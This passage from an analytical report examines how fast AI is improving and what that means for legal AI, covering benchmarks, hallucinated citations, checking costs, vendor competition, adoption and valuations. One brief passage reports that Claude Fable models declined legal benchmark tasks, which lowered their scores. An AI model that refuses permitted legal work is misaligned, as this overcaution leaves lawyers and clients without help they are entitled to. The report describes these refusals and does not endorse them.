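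Both effects could operate at once in work on pretraining data. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many kinds of data improvement just by training small models and comparing them. AI might therefore greatly speed up this work. But faster testing would not create more web text, so a shortage of data could still stall pretraining.

Companies could also slow down deliberately. In September, Pachocki called on AI companies to do so voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. In his model, small reductions would achieve little. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute delays the end of the 18-month period by only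 about four months, because the developer's compute keeps growing.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different expectations for 2027:

| Explanation | Expectation for 2027 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used up a backlog | OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.05 a year instead of 0.16 |
| Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI | Anthropic's scores keep rising at a steady rate, then more slowly once reinforcement learning can't take a larger share of compute |
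| AI speeds up research | Several developers improve faster and faster without faster growth in compute |
| Models differ in how well they use long outputs | Loss and ability keep diverging, but less on tests that allow only short answers |

OpenAI could test the backlog explanation by publishing a chart of each model's loss against its training compute, as Raschka has asked. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs explain the fall in loss. If they all lie below it by a similar amount, OpenAI probably applied a stock of improved methods at once. A gap that widens with each model would suggest that research is still accelerating, though a slow release of old ideas could look similar for a few months.

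The most useful figure from Anthropic would be the compute it spent on reinforcement learning for each model. A sharp rise in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist, especially if OpenAI's figures showed the same rise in 2024. It would also help to know when employees gained access to each internal model. If AI assistance is responsible for the acceleration, progress should speed up some months after a much better assistant becomes available, and other developers should speed up once they have assistants of similar quality.

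Companies could also measure AI's effect on research directly by giving randomly chosen teams the newest internal model while others keep an older one. This would still miss some of the effect, because a team that finishes its experiments sooner may have to wait for chips. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence that already exists, and Mowshowitz supports the idea because it would let lawmakers read METR's full report.

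## Whether better general models do better legal work

Two contributors to the January 2026 forecasts doubted that faster progress in general models would carry over to legal work. One of them, Horace Wu, who runs the legal-technology company Syntheia, told Artificial Lawyer that the big laboratories would keep releasing frontier models, "but with diminishing returns for legal use cases". He expected lawyers to stop asking which model was best and start asking which was good enough.

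In the second part of the predictions, Artificial Lawyer quotes Shawn Curran, chief executive of the legal AI company Jylo, as certain that legal AI would advance less in 2026 than AI for software development had in 2025. He contrasted programmers' documented libraries, which follow clear rules, with statutes, judgments and a firm's own know-how, which are much less structured. Jylo was working on the structured legal data that he thought would bring the real breakthrough, so he had a commercial interest in this view.

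### One test across successive models

LegalBench is a large open collection of short legal reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether a fact is relevant to a particular law. The evaluation company Vals AI has run it on about 150 models, which makes it the best legal test for comparing models over several years. The scores below come from the October 2026 edition of Vals AI's *LegalBench*.

| OpenAI model | Score | Wrong answers | Fall in wrong answers since the row above |
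|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 35.6% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.5% | 19.5% | 45% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 82.2% | 17.8% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% | 13.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.0% | 13.0% | 3% |

At first sight, this supports Wu. The gain shrank from 16 points to half a point, and the 100% maximum can't fully explain this, because the share of wrong answers also fell by a smaller proportion.

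However, the practical ceiling may be well below 100%. Vals AI considers the benchmark largely saturated, with the best models clustered near 88%. One sample question asks where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, on notifying a defendant of a lawsuit, but Rule 5, on serving later papers, also deals with notice. If a tenth of the questions had answers this debatable, a model that reasoned well might score only about 90%. The gap to a 90% ceiling would have shrunk by a quarter between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 4 points to 3.

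A harder test can show whether the models have stopped improving or the questions have become too easy to tell them apart. For Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers wrote research questions on US law, along with reference answers and an average of about nine points per question that a correct answer must contain. Each model works as an agent that can search case law and the web and read documents. An AI judge marks an answer as correct only if it contains every required point, a standard known as all-pass.

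The table compares the two tests. Each research figure is the average of a model's scores in eight practice areas, weighted by the number of questions. For the three leading models, these averages are within a point of the overall scores Vals AI gives.

| Earlier and later model | LegalBench | Legal research, all-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | 85.3%, 87.0% | 39%, 56% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.5%, 87.0% | 42%, 49% |
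| Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6 | 84.5%, 86.3% | 17%, 49% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 84.7%, 86.2% | 18%, 45% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Qwen 3.8 Max | 84.9%, 83.6% | 26%, 47% |

Within each pair, the models' LegalBench scores differ by at most two points, but the later model scored 7 to 32 points higher on research. Qwen's LegalBench score fell while its research score nearly doubled. The flattening of LegalBench scores therefore mostly reflects the benchmark itself rather than a lack of progress in legal work. Some of the gain in research may come from better use of search tools rather than better legal reasoning, but lawyers benefit either way.

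### Complete pieces of legal work

Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, wrote a benchmark that comes closer to a lawyer's assignments. In one task, the agent receives contracts from a company for sale, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. Harvey also uses the all-pass standard. In its *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, passing 7.1% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.6.

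A vendor has an interest in how people measure its field, but two outside organisations have since run the benchmark on 120 private tasks. In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 completed 14.2% of the tasks and 13 of 28 models completed none. Both organisations later changed their methods, so their newer figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

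OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored higher than its September predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the current versions of both benchmarks. The score rose from 8.6% to 15.0% in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* and from 7.1% to 16.3% in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. With 120 tasks, chance could shift each score by several points, but it is unlikely to have produced such similar gains in both runs. The newer model also cost less than half as much per task in the Artificial Analysis run.

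The best result in the Vals AI run was 27.1%, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which nevertheless met 96.3% of the individual criteria. These two figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose a task has 35 criteria and a model meets each one independently:

| Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 98% | 49% |
| 99% | 70% |

Progress therefore looks dramatic at this stage when measured by the all-pass score, but slow when measured by the share of criteria met. In the Artificial Analysis run, OpenAI's newer model missed about a third fewer criteria than its predecessor but completed three-quarters more tasks. A lawyer who rewrites every draft will notice the drop in missed criteria, but the rise in completed tasks matters more to someone who hopes to use the draft unedited. Vals AI prefers all-pass scoring because a mostly correct answer can seem sound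 while leaving out a critical point.

General ability doesn't guarantee good legal work. Anthropic's leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed only 7.2% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis run and 5.0% in the Vals AI run. Refusals may explain part of these low scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the earlier Fable 5 dropped in the rankings when evaluators counted refused questions as failures. But Artificial Analysis let another model take over when Fable 5.2 declined, so refusals are a weaker explanation for the 7.2% score.

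Wu was closer to right about models that are good enough. In the Vals AI run, Meta's Muse Ember completed 25.0% of tasks at $0.12 each, while Gemini 4 Argon completed 27.1% at $10.55 each. The difference is two or three tasks out of 120, which could easily be luck. A firm could reasonably choose the cheaper model, though it would still have to find what was missing from three-quarters of the work.

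### Law compared with software

Curran's explanation fits the detailed results fairly well. In Vals AI's research test, models correctly answered 37.8% of questions about regulatory frameworks, which are closer to the structured material he had in mind, but only 25.5% of questions that required identifying a legal test from precedents and applying it to facts. The score fell to 20.7% when a question involved reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagreed, and every model did worse on such questions. Average scores were about three times as high in health law as in family law.

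Questions about whether a rule was still good law, or how it had changed, were only about one point harder than average, so his warning that models trained on legal data are never up to date looks weaker than the rest of his argument. An agent that can search for recent law doesn't have to rely on its training data.

Curran didn't mention that developers can automatically check programs and mathematical proofs during training. For a legal memo, experts have to write the criteria for each question, and a person or another model has to apply them. This makes training more expensive and the reward less reliable.

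His forecast about pace is harder to judge than his reasons, because law and software have no common scale. A rise from 17% to 49% on research questions is fast by most standards, but it doesn't show whether AI improved more at legal work or at programming in 2025. The results are evidence against the idea that disorderly legal materials prevent rapid progress, though better-organised materials might have made it even faster.

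### Lawyers with and without AI

The most direct comparison with lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, which used 200 questions on US law. It followed a February 2025 report in which Harvey ranked first among several tools tested on seven other kinds of task, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Six law firms supplied questions and reference answers for the research study. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the anonymised answers for accuracy, sources and presentation.

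In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers to short legal research questions from lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialist legal products. The four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), while the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy, at 80%, but they scored six points higher on their sources. A general model could therefore already match specialist products on short research questions before the gains of 2026.

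The study probably overstates the AI products' advantage over lawyers. Lawyers tended to give short, direct answers and lost points for leaving things out, whereas the AI products wrote more. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out that most questions seemed to have a single answer and took the lawyers less than an hour. Scores were 14 points lower on average on questions covering more than one jurisdiction. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the established leaders in legal research were missing from the study.

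Vals AI reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions by an average of 31 points and that lawyers won the rest by an average of 9. This finding is hard to accept as it stands, because those margins would produce an overall gap of about 21 points, and the reported gap is 5 to 9.

Randomised trials measure how people perform when they have AI, which is more useful for a law firm to know. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave some law students GPT-4 and had others work without it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues later ran a similar trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, with OpenAI's first reasoning model and a specialist tool, Vincent AI. Both tools clearly improved quality as well as speed. The reasoning model introduced some invented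 material, while students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

The two trials suggest that moving to better models improved people's legal work. But the tasks and participants differed between them, and students on set exercises have no clients, colleagues or files from earlier matters. Both trials also used models much older than those of late 2026.

### Invented facts and citations

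A model can produce excellent legal work that still contains a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. The current version of the Artificial Analysis test compares each piece of work with its source documents. It gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per 100 tasks | Score |
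|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium effort | 90.5% | 3 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 93.8% | 6 | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 91.0% | 75 | 7.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum effort | 96.0% | 168 | 8.9% |

Of the top 15 models, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria but also hallucinated the most. The lowest hallucination rates are low enough to change how some lawyers work, but they only cover misstatements about documents the model was given. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, points out that a model doing legal research may instead cite a real case that doesn't support the argument. A program that only checks whether the case exists would miss that error.

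Courts are also finding more invented citations. Jacqueline Schafer, whose company Clearbrief sells software for checking filings, told Artificial Lawyer that there were 120 documented cases between April 2023 and May 2025 and 660 by December 2025. Law professor Harry Surden puts the number in US federal courts alone at 1,000 or more by April 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). The counts may cover different courts and kinds of error, so they don't form a single series, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

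The number of recorded cases depends on how many people use AI for filings, how often it invents a citation, how often users miss the error, and how often courts catch it. A better model directly reduces only the rate of invented citations. Suppose lawyers prepare 1,000 filings with AI, 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation, and the lawyers catch 90% of those drafts. Ten faulty filings reach the court. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, but lawyers use it for 10,000 filings and catch only 80% of the faulty drafts, 40 reach the court.

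Growth in use on that scale is plausible. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a study in which Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 court documents through a commercial detector of AI text. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind the detector's accuracy claims did not include legal text and that such detectors often flag human writing. The 18% is therefore uncertain, but a constant rate of false alarms can't explain the rise, because it would also have affected the 2023 documents.

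Lawyers may also check less carefully as models improve. Nicole Bradick of the legal services company Factor predicted in Artificial Lawyer that growing accuracy could lead lawyers to work on "auto-pilot". R Street Institute's *Due Processing* blames bad lawyers rather than AI and counts 38 states with rules or guidance on its use. Under either explanation, the court figures are a poor measure of how reliable the newest models are.

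### When checking takes most of the time

Checking the output also limits how much time a better model saves. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer reviews a 60-page supply agreement and writes a report on its risks. Without AI, reading the contract takes three hours and writing the report takes another three. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes giving instructions, still reads the whole contract to check the AI's draft report, and needs six minutes to correct each error.

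| | No AI | Older model, 5 errors | Better model, 1 error | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reading and checking | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Writing or correcting | 180 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 |
| Total | 360 minutes | 225 minutes | 201 minutes | 195 minutes |

The older model saves more than two hours. The better one makes 80% fewer errors but saves only another 24 minutes. A perfect model would save only six minutes more, because the lawyer wouldn't know the report was perfect and would still have to check it. A tool that halved the checking time, for instance by linking every statement to the right clause, would save 90 minutes with no improvement in the model. Long answers take longer to check. In Vals AI's research test, the lawyers' reference answers averaged 536 words,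 and every model wrote far more, up to about 2,300 words.

A much larger saving comes when the lawyer can safely skip part of the document. Suppose checking only the most important clauses takes one hour instead of three. At $500 an hour, this saves $1,000. If a full reading would have caught every serious error, the shortcut is worthwhile only when the chance of missing one, multiplied by its cost, is below $1,000. The chance must therefore be below 5% for an error that would cost $20,000, and below 0.1% for one that would cost $1 million.

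GPT-6.2 Astra produces three to six material hallucinations per 100 tasks, not counting important omissions. That rate is near the first limit and at least 30 times the second. The next improvement might therefore save two hours on a routine contract and almost no time on a major one. Returns from better models can look small for years and then jump when the error rate falls below the limit for a type of work. Neither Wu's forecast of diminishing returns nor a smooth benchmark curve shows these jumps.

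### Three bottlenecks outside the model

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) go further and argue that even very capable AI won't by default get clients the outcomes they want at a lower cost. Their report, which the legal publication Lawfare released in February, applies to law Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt to it. They name three bottlenecks in the American legal system.

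Most US states restrict who may practise law and who may own a law firm, and the rules on practice are often vague enough to deter companies from offering AI legal help to consumers. An article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology shows how much such rules matter. After Arizona removed its ownership restrictions, the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. In Utah, where the same AI models were available but the state tightened the entry requirements for its own scheme, the number fell from 39 to 11.

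The second bottleneck is competition between opponents. If AI lets one side prepare twice as many arguments, the other side has to answer them and can use AI to produce more of its own. Curl and colleagues compare this with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties exchange documents. Digital search made each document cheaper to review, but the parties had far more documents to request and search. Large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements also grew, from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

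These figures are only suggestive. Litigation costs can rise because companies grow or face more serious claims, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on discovery is limited. Longer contracts may also protect clients better, as one scholar they cite argues.

The third bottleneck is the speed at which people can decide. Even if AI instantly drafted 50 provisions that everyone knew to be free of errors, the client would still need time to understand what they mean for the business. Judges face a similar limit. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, and at a Stanford conference in April, Saxena heard of judges who already handled more than 100 cases on some mornings. Courts could let AI decide cases, but Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges and describe their wish for human involvement as a value judgement.

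However, much legal work has no opponent who can respond by producing more of it. A reader of AI as Normal Technology described a friend who had twice needed lawyers for similar matters. The first time, he paid for many hours of consultation. The second time, he had a chatbot prepare the document and paid a lawyer a fraction of the earlier fee to review it. AI as Normal Technology welcomed the example and agreed that simple tasks without an adversary can become cheaper. Wills and standard company documents could follow the same pattern, and a better model would make the lawyer's review shorter or occasionally unnecessary.

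More litigation can also be a benefit. If AI halves the cost of bringing a claim and twice as many people bring one, total spending stays the same, but half of those people would not have brought a claim before. The need for legal help is large. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, up to half of the low-income tenants facing eviction in New York appear in court without a lawyer, although the city guarantees them one. Some of the extra filings may also be easier to handle, since a judge quoted by The Executive Brief often finds the arguments of people without lawyers clearer when AI has helped to write them.

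This reply is most persuasive for simple matters and for people who currently get no legal help. It is much less persuasive for a lawsuit between two large companies, because both can afford the newest model and neither can risk using it less than the other. AI could make each lawyer in such a case far more productive without changing the client's bill.

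## What the pace of AI progress does to expectations for legal AI

Law firms and their clients make commitments that outlast several generations of AI models. A firm may sign a three-year software contract, and training a graduate into a senior lawyer takes much longer. The value of these commitments depends partly on how fast AI improves, so lawyers and vendors have to act on some forecast of the pace, even if they never state it.

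### Forecasts that depended on the pace

Daniel Lewis, chief executive of LegalOn, was one of the few people in the legal market to put a number on progress. He wrote in The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) that, if trends continued, the underlying models might be "nearly 4x better" by the end of the year. He expected lawyers to use AI for more tasks as a result, making products more valuable and increasing adoption. Lewis did not define "better", but if it means the length of task a model can complete, fourfold growth in a year is a doubling every six months. METR's figures imply roughly eightfold growth in the year to November. Scores on legal tests rose much less evenly than task length.

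Paul McGreal, a law professor at Creighton University, thought the year's biggest surprise might be a plateau, as people realised that scaling would not lead to AGI. He thought this would give lawyers time to experiment with AI, much as they had taken years to work out how to use personal computers. The plateau did not arrive in 2026, but his point that lawyers need time to experiment does not depend on it.

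Tara Waters of TLW Consulting told Artificial Lawyer that the AI laboratories would definitely not launch legal applications that competed with specialist vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they would stay away from legal advice, and she thought they probably earned better margins by licensing their models. She also thought chatbots were of limited use for legal work.

Lewis's company sells AI for reviewing contracts, so he had a commercial interest in his forecast, while McGreal had no obvious product to sell. At least 25 contributors to the National Law Review's collection worked for companies that sell legal technology. A commercial interest does not always produce optimism, however. Mathias Strasser, whose company Scissero sells legal AI, told Artificial Lawyer that the AI bubble might burst and that many "wrapper" companies, which build thin products on top of other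 companies' models, would struggle, an outcome that would hurt his competitors.

In a National Law Review survey, 77% of respondents did not expect AGI in 2026. The publication warned readers not to treat the survey as statistically reliable. Its editor had recruited respondents from his own professional network, and on average they knew much more about AI than a typical lawyer, so the result describes that group rather than the legal profession.

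Forecasters had also predicted a slowdown for 2025. *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S*, from the Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence at Mexico's Universidad Panamericana, scores 141 predictions by 68 people about legal AI that year. It rates 78 as correct, 42 as partly correct and 21 as wrong. It rejects the forecasts of slower model development, citing GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as historic breakthroughs. Calling them historic is a matter of judgement, but the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose quickly in 2025, which supports rejecting those forecasts.

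The scorecard is less reliable on adoption. It reports growth from 14% to 26% in 2025, but those are the figures for legal organisations in LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025). The survey appeared that April, so the figures mostly describe changes before the period the laboratory was scoring.

### When to buy and how long to sign for

Fast progress gives a buyer a reason to wait for a better system. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 on setting up a legal AI system that saves $150,000 a year after subscription fees. Over three years, the firm gains $250,000. If it waits a year and pays the same setup cost for a newer system, it has only two years of savings left in that period. Waiting pays only if the newer system saves more than $225,000 a year, or 50% more than the old one.

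A much better model may not save much more time. In the earlier example of a lawyer reviewing a supply agreement, a model with 80% fewer errors saved only 18% more time, because the lawyer still had to read the contract. Waiting to buy is even less attractive if the vendor can replace the model without making the customer repeat the setup. Fast progress is therefore a weaker reason to delay than it seems, though slower progress would strengthen the case for buying immediately.

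AI progress can be a reason to avoid long contracts if it makes equivalent tools cheaper. Suppose a tool costs $1,000 per lawyer per year, or $2,400 for three years at a 20% discount. If the price of an equivalent tool falls by 10% a year, three one-year contracts cost $2,710, so the long contract is cheaper. If the price falls by 40% a year, they cost $1,960. The break-even point is a fall of about 22% a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of switching vendors, which favours the longer contract.

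Two contributors to Artificial Lawyer expected prices to move in opposite directions. Omar Haroun, chief executive of Eudia, predicted that chief legal officers, under pressure from finance chiefs, would ask what a legal product added to the general AI their company already paid for, which would force prices down. J P Son, chief legal officer of Verbit, thought AI developers charged businesses too little to cover the cost of building models. He expected them to raise prices sharply at some point, which would damage some legal products built on those models.

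Both could be right. If general models keep improving, vendors will find it harder to charge extra for legal products, while developers that can no longer rely on investors may have to charge more for the underlying models. Vendors would then have higher costs and less room to raise prices. A customer with a long fixed-price contract would be protected, but only while the vendor stayed in business.

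### How long a vendor's additions keep their value

Legal AI vendors add legal data, instructions, security controls and links to other software to a general model. Better general models can make some of this work unnecessary. According to Sacra's *Harvey at $150M ARR* (2025), new reasoning models forced Harvey to scrap the legal model it had made by further training a general model. Harvey switched to combining models from several developers.

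A vendor's return on a new feature therefore depends on how long the feature stays ahead of general models. Suppose a feature costs $2 million to build and earns $200,000 a month. If general models match it after six months and customers stop paying, the vendor loses $800,000. If that takes two years, the vendor makes a profit of $2.8 million. A slowdown in AI progress would give vendors more time to recover such investments, but it would also give their direct competitors more time to copy the features.

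Harvey has since gone back to training legal models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reports that the company released one called Tenet, built on Kimi K3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well, so it can benefit from progress by several developers, whereas a vendor tied to one model depends on its supplier to keep up.

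Legal data should keep its value for longer than workflow software, because a better model can learn to compare contracts without help but still needs access to new court judgments. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a large database of US law, and sells tools that automate legal tasks. When Anthropic released a legal product in early 2026, Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described the threat as greater for those tools than for the database.

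### The AI laboratories enter the legal market

Waters's forecast failed within three weeks. On 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plugins (packages of instructions and tools for particular jobs) for its office assistant Claude Cowork. One reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. Goodman reports in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that the stock market reaction took about 15% off the value of Thomson Reuters, 14% off RELX (which owns LexisNexis), 13% off Wolters Kluwer and nearly 20% off LegalZoom.

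The plugins packaged abilities that Claude already had, so investors were responding to its developer's decision to sell to lawyers. The developer could have made that decision even if its models had stopped improving. A slowdown therefore may not protect vendors from competition with the laboratories. It might even encourage the laboratories to sell to lawyers, because a developer that cannot win customers with a much better model has more reason to build products around the one it has.

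Anthropic soon began working with the companies it had seemed to threaten. On 24 February, it announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reports that no similar sell-off followed. On 12 May, Anthropic made a much larger release, Claude for Legal, with 12 plugins for different kinds of practice and more than 20 connectors, which let Claude search and use other companies' software. Thomson Reuters and Harvey both supplied connectors. According to Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, each plugin first asks users how they work, including their standard contract positions and how much risk they accept.

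Other laboratories followed. In September, OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6 Astra with instructions for legal analysis and an index of US cases, statutes and regulations. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI запускає платформу штучного інтелекту, що зацікавило користувачів з юридичних фірм* that Google had expanded its own offer to lawyers the month before, and that OpenAI said Harvey and Legora would be able to build on Astra for Law. At first, only selected law firms had access. By 17 November, every business on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan could apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

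The laboratories still license their models to vendors, as Waters expected, and one could argue that their legal products complement the vendors' own. But Anthropic's plugins also review supplier contracts and carry out due diligence, which many vendors sell as their main product. Ambrogi (2026), in *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal*, observes that vendors were betting it was better to be part of Claude's ecosystem than outside it, and that nobody yet knew how this would turn out for companies with essentially the same workflows. Noah Waisberg of Zuva and Wu were closer to the truth than Waters. Waisberg had told Artificial Lawyer that a model developer might focus on law, and Wu told the National Law Review that direct competition from OpenAI and Anthropic would be no surprise.

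General products were already popular with lawyers. Of the Texas lawyers who used AI in 2026, 63% used ChatGPT and 30% used the most popular legal tool, Westlaw or its AI assistant CoCounsel. These figures count users and are a poor guide to revenue, since a firm may pay far more for a specialist tool than for a chatbot. Still, they make it harder for vendors to avoid Haroun's question about added value.

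### Adoption by law firms and legal departments

Blyd's second claim, that adoption would grow "exponentially", was right about the direction. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas lawyers using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share of law-firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% in one year. Among in-house lawyers, who work directly for companies, the share was 56%.

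The largest increase was among general counsel, who head companies' legal departments. Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites a survey in which the share reporting that their teams used generative AI rose from 44% to 87% in a year. That share cannot double again, so any further rapid growth in use has to come from each lawyer using AI more.

Some widely quoted figures for 2026 describe 2025. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) puts the share of organisations using generative AI at 40%, up from 22%, across law, tax and other fields. But Bad Faith's *AI ROI More Than a Feeling* notes that Thomson Reuters collected the answers in October and November 2025, before Blyd made his forecast. Adoption was already growing fast then, and Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms* (2025) reports that use by in-house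 lawyers had risen from 23% to 52% in a year. Harvey's customer numbers are better evidence for 2026. They rose from 1,300 organisations in March to more than 3,000 in September.

Blyd also expected law firms to build their own AI systems, and some did. Freshfields was working with Anthropic to develop systems that could carry out multi-step legal tasks. Christopher Kercher, a litigation partner with almost no programming experience, used Claude to build a platform for a trial. Anthropic chose to publicise these examples, so they don't show how common the practice was.

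LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes a survey from March and April in which 74% of professionals used AI several times a week, but the benefits lagged behind. Only 18% of respondents to the earlier Thomson Reuters survey said their organisations measured the return on AI, so most could not have known how large it was. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* adds that only 15% of organisations used agents, the kind of AI that improved most in 2026. Much of the year's progress may therefore not have reached ordinary legal work by then, and lawyers could keep expanding their use of AI for some time even if models stopped improving.

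### Revenue, valuations and the fear of missing out

Blyd's third claim was that revenue growth would slow, vendors would announce it less often, and customers would take longer to choose. But revenue announcements did not become rare. Harvey said in September that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $400 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* that Legora, a rival of Harvey, passed $200 million in October.

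Growth slowed in percentage terms at Harvey and Legora, but both companies were adding more dollars of revenue than before. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* estimates Harvey's recurring revenue at $195 million for 2025, almost four times the $50 million a year earlier. Passing $400 million in early September 2026 implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. Harvey therefore added about $145 million in the whole of 2025 and more than $200 million in just over eight months of 2026. Legora went from $1 million to $100 million in less than 18 months, doubling on average at least every 2.7 months, and then took almost six months to double again.

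Investors raised the valuations of both companies but paid less for each dollar of revenue:

| Company and date | Valuation | Multiple of recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey, December 2025 | $8 billion | 53 |
| Harvey, March 2026 | $11 billion | 44 |
| Harvey, September 2026 | $15.6 billion | 39 |
| Legora, March 2026 | $5.6 billion | 55 |
| Legora, October 2026 | $8.8 billion | 44 |

A falling multiple is normal for a company with less room to keep doubling, so it is not a sign that investors had lost confidence. They resisted somewhat on price, though. *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted more than $10 billion, but it settled for $8.8 billion.

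These multiples still require years of fast growth. Sacra puts Thomson Reuters' value at 4.8 times its revenue. If Harvey's multiple fell to that level in five years, its investors wanted a return of 20% a year, and it issued no new shares, Harvey would need about $8 billion in revenue, slightly more than Thomson Reuters' $7.7 billion. Its revenue would have to grow by 82% a year to get there. If it grew by only 50% a year, its revenue would be more than seven times as large as today, but the company would be worth about $14.6 billion, less than it was worth in September 2026.

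Slower model progress could therefore hurt investors in a company that was still doing well. Part of Harvey's growth depends on lawyers handing over tasks that models cannot yet do reliably, and lawyers would hand over fewer of them if models stopped improving. Faster progress would let Harvey take on more tasks but would also help the laboratories compete for them.

Funding did not slow either. The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence reports a record $2.4 billion in funding for all legal technology in 2025. In 2026, Harvey raised $750 million in two rounds and Legora raised $1.1 billion in two, together about three-quarters of the industry's 2025 total. This fits Blyd's more confident prediction that market leaders would attract more capital.

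The evidence on the fear of missing out is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) found in June that competition was the main reason law firms adopted AI, which suggests the fear was still strong. But a consultant quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* said many clients were asking whether a general AI subscription or a legal product was the better investment.

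Enthusiasm among frequent users also seemed to fall. In 2025, 73% of law-firm lawyers who used AI at least three times a week viewed it positively. A year later, Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 44% of frequent users saw both advantages and disadvantages, so at most 56% could have been simply positive. However, frequent users had grown from 27% of law-firm lawyers to 47%, and people who take up a technology later are often less keen on it, so the positive share may have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Positive frequent users made up about 20% of all law-firm lawyers in 2025 and could have made up as much as 26% in 2026.

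### Junior lawyers and time to train

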